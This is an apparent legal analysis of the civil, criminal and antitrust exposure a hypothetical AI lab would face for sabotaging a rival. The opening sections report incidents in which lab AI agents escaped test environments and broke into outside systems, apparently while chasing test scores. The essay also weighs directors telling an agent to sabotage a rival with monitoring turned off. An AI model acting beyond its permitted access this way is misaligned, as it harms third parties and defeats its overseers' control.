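In practice Lab A might have AI agents do most of this work. In several incidents in 2026, labs' agents broke into outside systems without being asked to. One was the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which Amodei gave as a reason for slowing down. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, in a test environment with one link to the outside. On 9 July the models found a flaw in that link. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took about 17,000 actions in under two days.

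Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations. It blamed a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no internet access. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. None of the companies described a plan to hurt a rival. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, thought the agents had been trying to get a high test score and had no longer-term scheme.

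Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports of the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The substitution matters because the law usually holds a company responsible for what its employees intend, but has no settled rule holding it responsible for what its software "intends".

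A federal appeals court has leaned towards treating AI agents as tools of their users. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim against Perplexity, whose AI agent shopped on Amazon's website for users. The Act concerns access by a person, and the court considered the agent "a tool, not a person" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the court treated the user as the one accessing Amazon's computers, partly because the agent's communications passed through the user's computer. The ruling was preliminary, and the court left room for a different result if an agent is more autonomous or the AI company's servers contact the website directly.

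This reasoning is bad for Lab A if it orders an attack. If an agent is a tool, then Lab A, as both its developer and its user, has used a tool to break into Lab B. It shouldn't matter much that the agent chose how to break in, because Lab A wanted the intrusion.

A company that gave no such order has a much better defence. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* disputes an Above the Law article that it describes as attributing the necessary intent to the models. It argues that this would amount to granting the agent personhood, and that OpenAI's staff did not intend a break-in either. They did not know that Hugging Face was involved until the break-in was over.

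Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors might use the reckless-damage offence to get around the problem. They argue that deliberately disabling safeguards on a model built to exploit software flaws, while leaving it some connection to the outside, could show disregard of a known risk. But even this offence requires an intentional break-in, and recklessness is enough only for the damage.

The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not quite match OpenAI's situation. In both, the defendant meant its software to reach other people's machines, while OpenAI had tried to keep its models inside a test environment. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a car owner's hacking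 claim to proceed after the carmaker's remote software update caused damage that the company had not intended.

Lawyers disagree about how far repeated incidents change this. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney interviewed by Johnson, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents could do. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not look to a CFAA charge under current law. Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. Kajunju's argument would make it harder for later companies to plead ignorance, but knowing that a test might go wrong still falls short of intending a break-in. A company that was practically certain its next test would break into someone's network would face much greater legal risk.

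Lab A's directors might try to exploit this uncertainty. According to Just Security, the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from crimes that require knowledge or intent. The directors might therefore tell an agent to make sure Lab B misses its launch date, switch off the monitoring, and avoid asking how the agent plans to do it. This would still be risky, because courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, and a jury could infer an intent to sabotage from the instruction itself.

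The agent's own records could matter too. Lowenstein Sandler says that whether an agent understood it was acting on real systems is potentially one of the most consequential facts. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence of a live internet connection. A record of that belief would help a company argue that what happened was an accident. But if Lab A's agent recorded that it was attacking Lab B because Lab A wanted a delay, the record would be some of the best evidence against the directors.

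A company that merely failed to prevent an attack can still face civil claims. The CFAA's right to sue is a poor basis for a negligence claim because it excludes claims for negligent software design. Ohm suggested using state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices instead, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### Investigations and a proposed change to the law

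Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that no prosecutor had filed criminal charges over the OpenAI incidents by 13 October 2026. Tucker reports that the FBI had announced no investigation by 24 September. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that it would pursue people who created models intending to commit a crime. That description would exclude a lab whose test went wrong, but it fits Lab A fairly well if Lab A builds an agent to attack Lab B. In June, President Trump had ordered the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally.

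State officials have moved faster. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general warned OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, according to Mack's *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (2026). California's attorney general then sent the company an investigative subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into its models' cybersecurity risks, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports. Senator Josh Hawley has opened a congressional investigation.

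Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report, developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Under that rule, Lab A could be guilty of a crime even if prosecutors never found an order to attack Lab B.

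## What could the rival recover in a civil suit?

If Lab A destroys Lab B's training run, Lab B can probably recover the cost of repeating it and some months of lost profit. It probably can't recover what it would have earned by winning the race, because nobody could prove that figure with reasonable certainty. If Lab A only hires Lab B's best engineers or outbids it for chips, Lab B may recover nothing.

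Most of these claims arise under state tort law. California's version matters most, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there.

### Disabling a data centre

Lab B can sue over a break-in under the CFAA, and it can add two older property claims. The milder one is trespass to chattels, which is intentional interference with someone's movable property, such as a computer, that harms the property or the owner's use of it. The leading case on computers is the Supreme Court of California's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent thousands of Intel employees six e-mails criticizing the company's employment practices. Intel complained that its staff had lost time reading the messages and trying to block them. The court ruled for Hamidi because Intel's computers had worked normally throughout, and the staff's lost time was not an injury to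 the computers.

Lab B would have no such trouble if Lab A shut down Lab B's servers or severely slowed them with a flood of requests. But this claim covers only the actual loss from the damage or the lost use.

Conversion, the more serious claim, covers interference so severe that the defendant should pay the property's full value. Lab B would have to show that it owned the property or had a right to possess it, that Lab A wrongfully took or destroyed it, and that Lab B lost money as a result. Burnt-out chips clearly qualify, and deleted model weights probably do too. Conversion traditionally concerned physical objects, but in *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a federal appeals court applying California law held that an internet domain name could be converted.

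Lab B may not own the machines, since many AI companies rent computing power. The cloud provider would then have the claim for the damaged hardware, and Lab B could sue Lab A for disrupting its contract with the provider.

### Inducing a chip supplier to break its contract

Suppose a supplier has promised Lab B 100,000 AI chips by June, and Lab A pays the supplier to break that promise. To win a claim for interference with contract, Lab B must prove five things, which Justice Liu (2020) lists in *Ixchel Pharma, LLC v. Biogen, Inc.*: a valid contract, Lab A's knowledge of it, intentional acts designed to cause a breach or disruption, an actual breach or disruption, and resulting damage. Lab A can be liable even if all it did was offer the supplier a higher price.

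Competition does not justify persuading someone to break a contract. In *Imperial Ice Co. v. Rossier* (Traynor, 1941), an ice seller sold his business and promised not to compete in the area, then started again there with ice from a new supplier. The court held that the buyer's successor could sue the supplier for actively persuading the seller to break his promise. The supplier would not have been liable for merely selling him ice as usual.

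Lab A can therefore buy every chip that the supplier has not yet promised to anyone. If the supplier has promised more chips than it can make, Lab A can insist on its own order even though Lab B's will then be late. But a plaintiff doesn't have to show that disruption was the defendant's main purpose, only that the defendant knew it was substantially certain. So Lab A would take a real risk if it bid for the supplier's entire output knowing that Lab B had already bought half.

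Lab A could try to rely on a safety exception. Traynor wrote that a person may induce the breach of a contract whose enforcement would be "injurious to health, safety, or good morals". One of the cases he cited, *Brimelow v. Casson* (1924), excused people who had persuaded English theatres to break contracts with a manager who paid chorus women so little that some turned to prostitution. This exception is separate from the defence of private necessity and is probably Lab A's best argument in this part of the law. But Lab A trains the same kind of system on the same kind of chips, so a judge would want to know why only Lab B's system is dangerous.

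The law is much more favorable to Lab A if the supplier is free to end its contract with the rival. In *Ixchel*, a small drug company of that name was developing a treatment with a partner, Forward, which could end their agreement on 60 days' notice. Biogen, a larger company, agreed to pay Forward $1.25 billion in a patent settlement that also required Forward to end the agreement with Ixchel. Forward gave notice, and Ixchel could not find another partner.

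The court held that Ixchel had to show an independently wrongful act, one that was unlawful for some reason other than the interference itself. The same rule covers interference with prospective business, such as customers who are likely to sign but haven't yet. Without this requirement, Liu reasoned, a company could be sued for making an honest, better offer. California largely uses this rule to separate hard competition from tort. Lab A may use money to win away Lab B's uncommitted suppliers and customers, but not fraud, threats or hacking.

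An exclusive deal can itself be the unlawful act if it restrains trade too much. Ixchel argued that Biogen's deal did, and the court said judges must weigh the harm such a clause does to competition against its benefits. Lab A's legal position would be weaker if it bought out the only supplier Lab B could use.

### Hiring away a whole team

Most engineers at American labs work at will, so they can leave whenever they like. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the Supreme Court of California said that a company does not commit a tort merely by offering a rival's at-will employees better jobs. The court quoted Judge Learned Hand's warning that the opposite rule "would put an end to any kind of competition".

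The two lawyers in *Reeves* lost anyway because of how they left their immigration firm. They quit without notice after printing contact details for 2,200 clients from its database, and one of them had erased many of its computer files. Nine employees left within 60 days, and 144 clients moved to the lawyers' new firm within a year. The court upheld an award of about $20,000 for the cost of recruiting new staff because the unlawful acts had helped cause the employees to leave.

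Lab A could therefore hire the whole team that trains Lab B's models, and Lab B would have no interference claim if Lab A used only money and persuasion. Lab B would have a claim if Lab A had first wrecked its computers so that the engineers lost hope and left, or had lied to them about Lab B's finances. The rule is also different for engineers on fixed-term contracts, because leaving early would be a breach.

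Lab B might claim instead that its trade secrets were stolen, but that is hard to prove from employee departures alone. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of taking its trade secrets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that xAI failed to show that OpenAI had induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate them. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge did not let xAI amend its complaint again because it still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information.

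### Warning the public about a rival's model

If Lab A falsely warns the public that Lab B's new model is dangerous, Lab B could sue for trade libel, which is a false factual statement that disparages a product. Lab B would have to show that Lab A knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and it would usually have to identify specific lost sales. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled for a magazine that had misdescribed how a loudspeaker sounded, because the evidence did not show a knowing or reckless falsehood.

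The Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false advertising, is riskier for Lab A because it doesn't require proof that the advertiser knew the claim was false. Under *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (Clifton, 2023), the plaintiff must show a false statement of fact in a commercial advertisement that tends to deceive a substantial part of its audience and is likely to influence what they buy. The statement must also enter interstate commerce and either injure the plaintiff or be likely to. Lab A could therefore be liable for a sincere mistake in a sales presentation, but probably not for one in a letter to Congress.

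In that case, Malwarebytes' security program had labelled a competitor's products "malicious", "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". The court treated the first two labels as factual, because a security company's customers would take them to mean malware, and software either is malware or isn't. It found "potentially unwanted" too vague to be factual. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, arguing that all three were opinions and that the ruling would make security companies afraid to flag bad software. His worry applies even more to AI, where experts disagree about what makes a model dangerous.

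If Lab A writes that releasing the model is reckless and sets out the facts behind that view, it is giving an opinion and is fairly safe. It is also fairly safe if it truthfully reports that the model gave usable instructions for making a weapon in 14 of 100 tests. But a true statement can still violate the Lanham Act if it misleads, for example if Lab A advertises its own model as the safer choice and omits that its own model gave such instructions in 20. Malwarebytes argued in a later round of its case, covered in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (2024), that it had misled nobody because it disclosed its definitions and criteria. Lab A would be wise to publish its test methods too.

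A knowing lie carries far more legal risk. If Lab A announces that Lab B's model has escaped onto the internet, knowing that it hasn't, Lab B can sue for trade libel and perhaps under the Lanham Act. Lab B can also sue over the loss of customers who were about to sign. That claim requires an independently wrongful act, and Clifton accepted that false advertising can be one. If Lab A adds that Lab B is hiding the escape, it also attacks Lab B's honesty. In some such cases, as *Erlich v. Etner* notes, a business can recover for libel without proving specific losses.

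### What a lost training run is worth

Compensatory damages are meant to put the plaintiff where it would have been without the wrong. Lab B can use its own accounts to prove what it spent on chips, electricity and staff. The cost of the delay is much harder to prove.

An ambitious claim for lost profits can fail, as it did in *Sargon v. Univ. Southern Cal* (2012). Sargon, a small company whose annual profits had peaked at about $101,000, hired the university to test a new dental implant that one witness called "world changing". A jury found that the university had broken the contract and awarded $433,000. Sargon also sought lost profits, which its expert estimated at $220 million to $1.18 billion, depending on how innovative the jury thought the implant was. He assumed that Sargon would have grown to match one of the six companies that dominated the world market. The trial judge excluded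 his testimony as speculative, and the Supreme Court of California agreed.

Lab B is in a better position because it is an established business, so courts will estimate its lost profits from past sales. They also accept rougher estimates when the defendant's wrongdoing made the loss hard to measure. But if Lab B says the ruined run would have produced the first superhuman AI, it is making much the same argument as Sargon.

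Suppose Lab B has just finished a $1 billion training run when Lab A destroys the weights and every backup. Repeating the run costs another $1 billion and takes three months, which uses up Lab B's three-month lead over the next lab. Lab B's last two models each added about $150 million a month to its profits. It would have replaced the new model on a fixed date, so the delay permanently deprives it of three months of those profits. Lab B also spends $50 million investigating the attack and repairing its systems. Its economist testifies that the lead gave it an extra 10% chance of future profits worth $100 billion.

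| Claim | Amount | Would a court award it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run | $1 billion | Very likely |
| Three months of lost profit | $450 million | Probably, given the earlier launches |
| Investigation and repair | $50 million | Very likely |
| The lost chance of dominance | $10 billion | Probably not |

Lab B would recover about $1.5 billion. It could not also claim all the profits it expected from the first run, because the award pays for a second run that will earn most of them.

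A jury could add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. California allows them if clear and convincing evidence shows malice, oppression or fraud, and a company generally pays them only if its senior management took part in the wrong or approved it. The trial judge in *Reeves* refused them because he attributed the lawyers' behaviour to "immaturity". Lab A's directors would struggle to make that argument about a plan they had approved at a board meeting, although a jury that believed they were trying to save lives might be more lenient. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that when compensatory damages are large, the Constitution may limit punitive damages to about the same amount. Lab A would then owe about $3 billion. A successful antitrust claim would instead bring treble damages.

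### Emergency injunctions

Uncertainty about Lab B's losses reduces its damages but helps it get an injunction, because courts usually grant one only when money can't repair the harm. Lab B would first ask for a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can issue one within days, sometimes without hearing from Lab A, but in that case the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. To get a preliminary injunction after that, Lab B must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the injunction would serve the public interest.

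Lab A could raise its safety fears under the last of these. They might carry some weight in a dispute about a chip contract, but very little in a hacking case. Judges are also extremely reluctant to ban speech before a trial has shown it to be false, so even a dishonest warning could circulate for months.

### Whether damages are only a price

Compensatory damages are a weak deterrent for a company that expects to transform the world economy, because courts base them on what Lab B can prove it lost rather than what Lab A hoped to gain. If ending Lab B's lead is worth the economist's $10 billion to Lab A, Lab A still comes out $7 billion ahead after paying the full $3 billion.

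If Lab A ignores an injunction, a judge can keep raising the fines and can jail executives who defy the order. Lab B can also sue Lab A's directors and engineers personally, since people who take part in a tort are liable for it. California generally bars insurers from covering a person's own wilful wrongdoing. Lab B's lawyers can demand internal messages and question the engineers under oath, and what they find may reach prosecutors.

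Lab A would also have to survive until its transformation arrived. It needs outside money for chips, and investors would notice a claim for billions of dollars years before any verdict. If Lab A lost in a California state court, it would normally have to post a bond of at least $4.5 billion to delay paying the $3 billion while it appealed.

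## Would preventing a catastrophe excuse breaking the law?

Fear of an AI catastrophe would almost certainly not excuse Lab A for breaking into Lab B's network. The necessity defence lets a defendant argue that a crime was justified because it prevented a greater harm, but courts developed it for emergencies such as fires and storms at sea. A judge would probably reject the defence before the jury heard about the risk of extinction. The result could be different if Lab B's system were already out of control and nobody else could stop it in time.

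### What a defendant has to show

The federal appeals court that covers California set out the usual elements in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Schoon* (1991). About thirty protesters had entered a tax office in Tucson, splashed fake blood around and obstructed its work because they opposed US involvement in El Salvador. The court required evidence that the defendants:

- chose the lesser of two evils
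- acted to prevent imminent harm
- reasonably expected their conduct to prevent that harm directly
- had no legal alternative

A judge can keep the defence from the jury if the evidence falls short on any one of these.

The court's examples of real necessity include a prisoner who escapes from a burning jail and a lost hiker who takes food from a cabin. In each case the crime itself removes the danger. The Tucson protest could work only if Congress changed its mind, so the court ruled out the defence for all "indirect civil disobedience", in which people break one law to protest against a different law or policy.

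That ban shouldn't cover Lab A, because it would be acting directly against the AI development it fears. Its position is closer to another of the court's examples, in which a city orders a suspected carcinogen added to the drinking water and people physically block the delivery. But Lab A would still have to meet all four elements of the defense.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute wrote as a template for state criminal law, offers a broader defense. Its section 3.02, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Justification*, covers conduct that the defendant believes necessary to avoid a greater evil, and doesn't require the evil to be imminent. The directors' sincere belief would help them here, but according to a treatise on the legal database vLex, the judge or jury decides which evil is greater.

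Few defendants can use this version. Hoffheimer found in *Codifying Necessity* that Congress and most states have refused to enact any form of the defence, and that the states that did enact one restricted it heavily. Hawaii copied most of the Code's wording but added the word "imminent" (Hawaii Revised Statutes, *Choice of evils*). Delaware requires that the danger arose "through no fault of the defendant", according to Pocket Law's *Justification — Choice of evils*. California's courts recognize the defence without a general statute, but the state's standard jury instructions deny it to anyone who substantially contributed to the emergency.

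### Whether federal law has the defence at all

In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), a group that supplied marijuana to seriously ill patients argued that the patients' medical need excused its conduct. The Supreme Court called it an "open question" whether federal judges can ever recognize a necessity defence that Congress has not enacted. It ruled on the narrower ground that the defence fails when the legislature has already made a "determination of values", and Congress had exempted only government-approved research from its ban on marijuana. Justice Stevens, joined by two colleagues, warned against reading the decision as more than a ruling on marijuana.

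A prosecutor could argue that Congress made a similar choice in the CFAA when it exempted police and intelligence agencies but not private companies. Lab A could reply that Congress was thinking about ordinary investigations and never weighed computer damage against extinction. That reply seems reasonable, but even if a court accepted it, Lab A would still have to prove the elements of the necessity defense.

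### How the pipeline activists fared

Climate activists have tried to use the necessity defence for actions against climate change, which, like AI risk, is a global danger with many contributors. On 11 October 2016, activists in four states closed valves on pipelines that carried oil from Canada. The Civil Liberties Defense Center, which represented most of them, says they stopped 15% of US crude oil imports for nearly a day.

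| State | Did the trial judge allow the defence? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Yes, but he later cut most of the evidence for it | The judge acquitted all three defendants for lack of proof |
| North Dakota | No | A jury convicted Michael Foster, who got a year in prison |
| Montana | No | A jury convicted Leonard Higgins, who got a deferred sentence |
| Washington | No | A jury convicted Ken Ward; an appeals court reversed in 2019 |

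In Minnesota, a judge allowed climate activists to use the necessity defence, and prosecutors appealed and lost. But no jury ever considered whether the climate emergency justified what the activists did. The judge required a peril that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no alternative, according to the Albert Lea Tribune's *Judge tosses charges midtrial against 3 activists*. Days before the trial, he severely restricted the activists' evidence and witnesses, as the Climate Disobedience Center's *Reflections from the Minnesota Valve Tuners Trial* recounts. He then acquitted them because prosecutors hadn't proved damage to the pipeline. The chains that the activists had cut did not count as part of the pipeline, according to Unicorn Riot's *Charges Dismissed in Pipeline Shutdown Case*.

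A North Dakota jury also found the man who filmed Foster guilty of conspiracy (MPR News, 2017). Lab A's minor helpers could face the same charge.

The Washington appeal is the most useful precedent for Lab A. The court held that Ward had a right to put his defence to a jury, partly because he had evidence that decades of lawful campaigning had failed. Unlike Lab A, however, Ward was not a competitor of the company he targeted.

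Even a sympathetic judge may feel unable to allow the defence. In an earlier Washington case, the judge let five activists who had blocked an oil train present their evidence, then told the jury to disregard it. He said he thought they were part of the solution to climate change but that he was "bound by legal precedent", according to Common Dreams (2016). In London, a judge withdrew the defence from climate activists who had disrupted a train, and a "regretful" jury convicted them. Eco-Business' *Climate activists found guilty over London train protest by 'regretful' jury* reports that the judge and the prosecutor feared that allowing the defence would "open the floodgates".

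### The blockade of OpenAI

AI activists have done no better with the necessity defense so far. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. The lawyer for one of them, a retired engineering teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, planned to argue that the risk of extinction made the blockade necessary, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

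Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for a Stop AI protester, but the jury convicted her on all four counts in June 2026. The jurors were not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026). Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge dismissed one count on free-speech grounds and sentenced her to 14 days in jail.

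Her case is only weak evidence about Lab A's chances. Chaining an office door on a Saturday doesn't stop anyone from training a model, so she would have had trouble proving causation whatever the jury thought of the danger. Destroying the model would make causation easier to prove, but most of the other elements of the defense harder.

### The best case for Lab A

Lab A's lawyers would start by citing people at the leading labs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, Axios reported. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The lawyers could also cite California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI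 lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

If a court accepts figures like Hubinger's, the comparison of evils looks easy. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people means an average of 800 million deaths. If destroying Lab B's model reduced the total risk by one hundredth of a percentage point, it would save an average of 800,000 lives, at the cost of a training run worth perhaps $1 billion.

Lab A could also argue that if nobody can stop Lab B's system once it is running, the last chance to act comes before anyone can see the harm. The Ninth Circuit's list of traditional necessity cases includes sailors who mutinied because they thought their ship was unseaworthy, and they did not have to wait until it was sinking.

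To argue that it had no lawful alternative, Lab A could say that it had asked the government for help and that the Treasury Secretary had publicly ruled out a pause.

### Where the defence breaks down

The 10% figure is Hubinger's personal judgment, and other experts would testify that it is far too high. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its own misalignment risk rating only from "very low" to "low", according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. That rating does not contradict Hubinger's estimate, which covers the next ten years of AI, but a prosecutor would show it to the jury. Because the estimate also covers AI from every developer, Lab A would have to show how much of the danger came from Lab B and how much of that its attack removed. An attack could even increase the danger if Critch is right that rivals who fear sabotage race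 harder.

Labs have also challenged this kind of evidence in court. OpenAI's chief executive signed a public warning about extinction in 2023, yet the company later asked a court to exclude Russell's testimony as "speculative" and "alarmist" in Elon Musk's lawsuit over its conversion from a charity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The judge barred Russell from discussing extinction, as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports. That ruling is of limited help to a prosecutor, because extinction was not at issue in Musk's lawsuit but would be the basis of Lab A's defence.

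Imminence is harder for Lab A to show. Its directors believe that Lab B will "soon" build something uncontrollable, but they can't say which training run will do it, or whether any will. The sailors, by contrast, had the ship in front of them. A judge is unlikely to count a danger that may arrive sometime in the next ten years as imminent, because every lab that shares Hubinger's estimate could then lawfully attack every other lab today.

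The attack might also achieve very little. In the earlier example, Lab B could repeat its training run in three months, and the attack would not delay Lab C. A prosecutor could quote Yudkowsky, who firmly believes in the danger but argues that ruining one AI company would not prevent it.

Lawful alternatives would probably defeat Lab A's necessity defense. The Ninth Circuit accepts that an alternative must be reasonable, so a prisoner in a burning jail need not wait for a rescuer who might never come. But when a defendant objects to government policy, the court counts possible action by Congress as an alternative, however unlikely it is. That rule could apply to Lab A, which objects partly to the government allowing Lab B to continue.

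Officials can also move quickly against a particular system. Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models after Amazon told it about a way to bypass their safeguards, and that Anthropic then shut off access to both. Officials might therefore act on evidence about one dangerous model even though the Treasury Secretary has refused to pause the whole industry.

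Finally, Lab A builds the same technology and makes money from it. The judge in Musk's case noticed a similar problem. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her remark that Musk, "despite these risks", was creating a company in "the exact same space". In California or Delaware, Lab A's own part in the race could defeat the defence outright. Even under the Model Penal Code, jurors would ask why a company that feared this technology so much hadn't stopped building it, and why its attempt to prevent a catastrophe also removed its main competitor.

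Lab A could not justify the attack as defence of others either. That defence permits reasonable force against someone who is using, or about to use, unlawful force on another person. Training a model is legal, and Lab B's engineers do not intend to hurt anyone.

### Who pays for the damage

Necessity is also a defence in tort, in both public and private forms. Public necessity covers someone who destroys property to save a community. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), San Francisco's chief magistrate, John Geary, had blown up a house to stop a fire from spreading. The owner sued for the belongings he could otherwise have carried out, and the Supreme Court of California held that Geary was not liable.

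Private necessity covers someone who protects their own interests or those of a few others. It excuses them for entering another person's property, but they must still pay for any damage they cause. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock in Minnesota during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court thought the crew had behaved sensibly, but it made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage because the owner had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense.

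Lab A would claim public necessity, a defence open to private parties, because it says it is saving everyone. Here too, the danger must be imminent and the response reasonable. Geary also had much better evidence than Lab A would. The court was satisfied that the fire would have consumed the house anyway, so the owner lost little that he could have kept. If Lab A is right about Lab B's model, the model was similarly worthless, because it would have destroyed its owner along with everyone else. But nobody could observe that outcome after a successful attack, so the court would have evidence only of a ruined asset and a competitor that gained from ruining it.

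A judge who thought that Lab A had acted reasonably but mostly in its own interest might apply the rule in *Vincent*. Lab A would then owe the roughly $1.5 billion in the earlier example but would probably avoid punitive damages. It is unclear whether either form of the defence applies to a civil claim under the CFAA.

### Facts that would make the defence plausible

Suppose Lab A's security staff discover that Lab B's agents have escaped and are shutting down hospital computers. The agents are running on one group of rented servers and will finish copying themselves elsewhere within an hour. Lab A calls Lab B, the cloud provider and the FBI, but none can act in time. One of Lab A's engineers then uses a flaw in the servers' software to disconnect them, without deleting anything, and immediately reports what they did.

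This is much closer to blowing up a house in the path of a fire, because the harm is visible and under way, and the act stops it and does little damage. The timescale is realistic too, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for less than two days. It would still be uncertain whether federal law recognises the defence, but a judge might well let Lab A present it to a jury. The same facts would not justify wiping Lab B's weights the following week, because by then the authorities could step in.

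A long-planned attack would almost never fit this description. If Lab A's board had months to prepare a break-in, it could also have taken its evidence to the government in that time.

### Whether jurors or prosecutors might be lenient

Jurors can acquit a defendant who is plainly guilty, and prosecutors can't appeal. In Utah, a jury acquitted activists who had taken two piglets from a farm, even though the judge had excluded most of the evidence about how the animals lived. Dorf on Law's *Acquittal, Nullification, and Winning by Losing* (2025) cautions that such a verdict helps later defendants only if they can count on other juries to do the same. Lab A's directors would also be less sympathetic than the animal rescuers, because their company would benefit from stopping a competitor.

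A prosecutor might well decline to charge the engineer who disconnected the servers, but would be less likely to excuse a secret attack on a competitor. San Francisco's prosecutors were not lenient even about a chained door. In *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business*, the San Francisco District Attorney said that Kaufmyn's conviction rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end".

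If a jury convicted Lab A's directors, the judge could consider their motives and impose shorter sentences. The president could pardon them for federal crimes, but California could still prosecute them under its own hacking law, and Lab B could still sue.

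## When does beating rivals become illegal monopolization?

Lab A breaks US monopoly law only if it gains or keeps monopoly power, or comes dangerously close to gaining it, by shutting rivals out rather than by building a better model. Based on published market shares, no frontier lab clearly has that much power over business customers, so most aggressive commercial tactics would probably survive a lawsuit today. But this defence would weaken as Lab A's plan succeeded, because stopping all its rivals would give it a monopoly.

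### What section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it a crime to monopolize trade or attempt to, although the government nearly always brings civil cases. The Supreme Court gave the standard test in *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), which concerned a company with 87% of the national business in centrally monitored burglar and fire alarms. The plaintiff must first prove that the defendant has monopoly power, meaning it can control prices or exclude competition in a defined market. The plaintiff must then prove that the defendant gained or kept this power wilfully, through what lawyers call exclusionary conduct, and not through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident".

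A plaintiff can also sue over an attempt to monopolize that has not succeeded. In *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993), two distributors of a shock-absorbing material for sports goods had won a jury verdict after losing their supply. The Supreme Court overturned the judgment because the distributors had not shown that the defendants were close to controlling any market. The Court held that a plaintiff must prove exclusionary conduct, a specific intent to monopolize, and a dangerous probability of success.

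Courts have no fixed market-share threshold for monopoly power, but many start from Judge Learned Hand's remark in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (Alcoa, 1945) that 90% of a market is enough, 60% or 64% is doubtful, and 33% is certainly too little. A claim of attempted monopolization can succeed with a smaller share. In *Rebel Oil v. Atlantic Richfield* (1995), the Ninth Circuit accepted that 44% could be enough for such a claim if new competitors would struggle to enter the market and existing ones could not expand.

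### Defining a market for frontier AI

A court would define the market by asking what customers would switch to. Economists test a proposed market by imagining that one company controls every product in it and raises the price by about 5%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would leave, the market is too narrow. Lab B's lawyers would therefore argue that nothing can replace a frontier model, while Lab A's lawyers would point to cheaper models, especially those whose weights anyone can download.

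Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, that Anthropic had 40% of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. xAI (2025), now called SpaceXAI, proposed a different market, generative AI chatbots, in its complaint against Apple and OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI had at least 80% of that market and that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had only a few percent.

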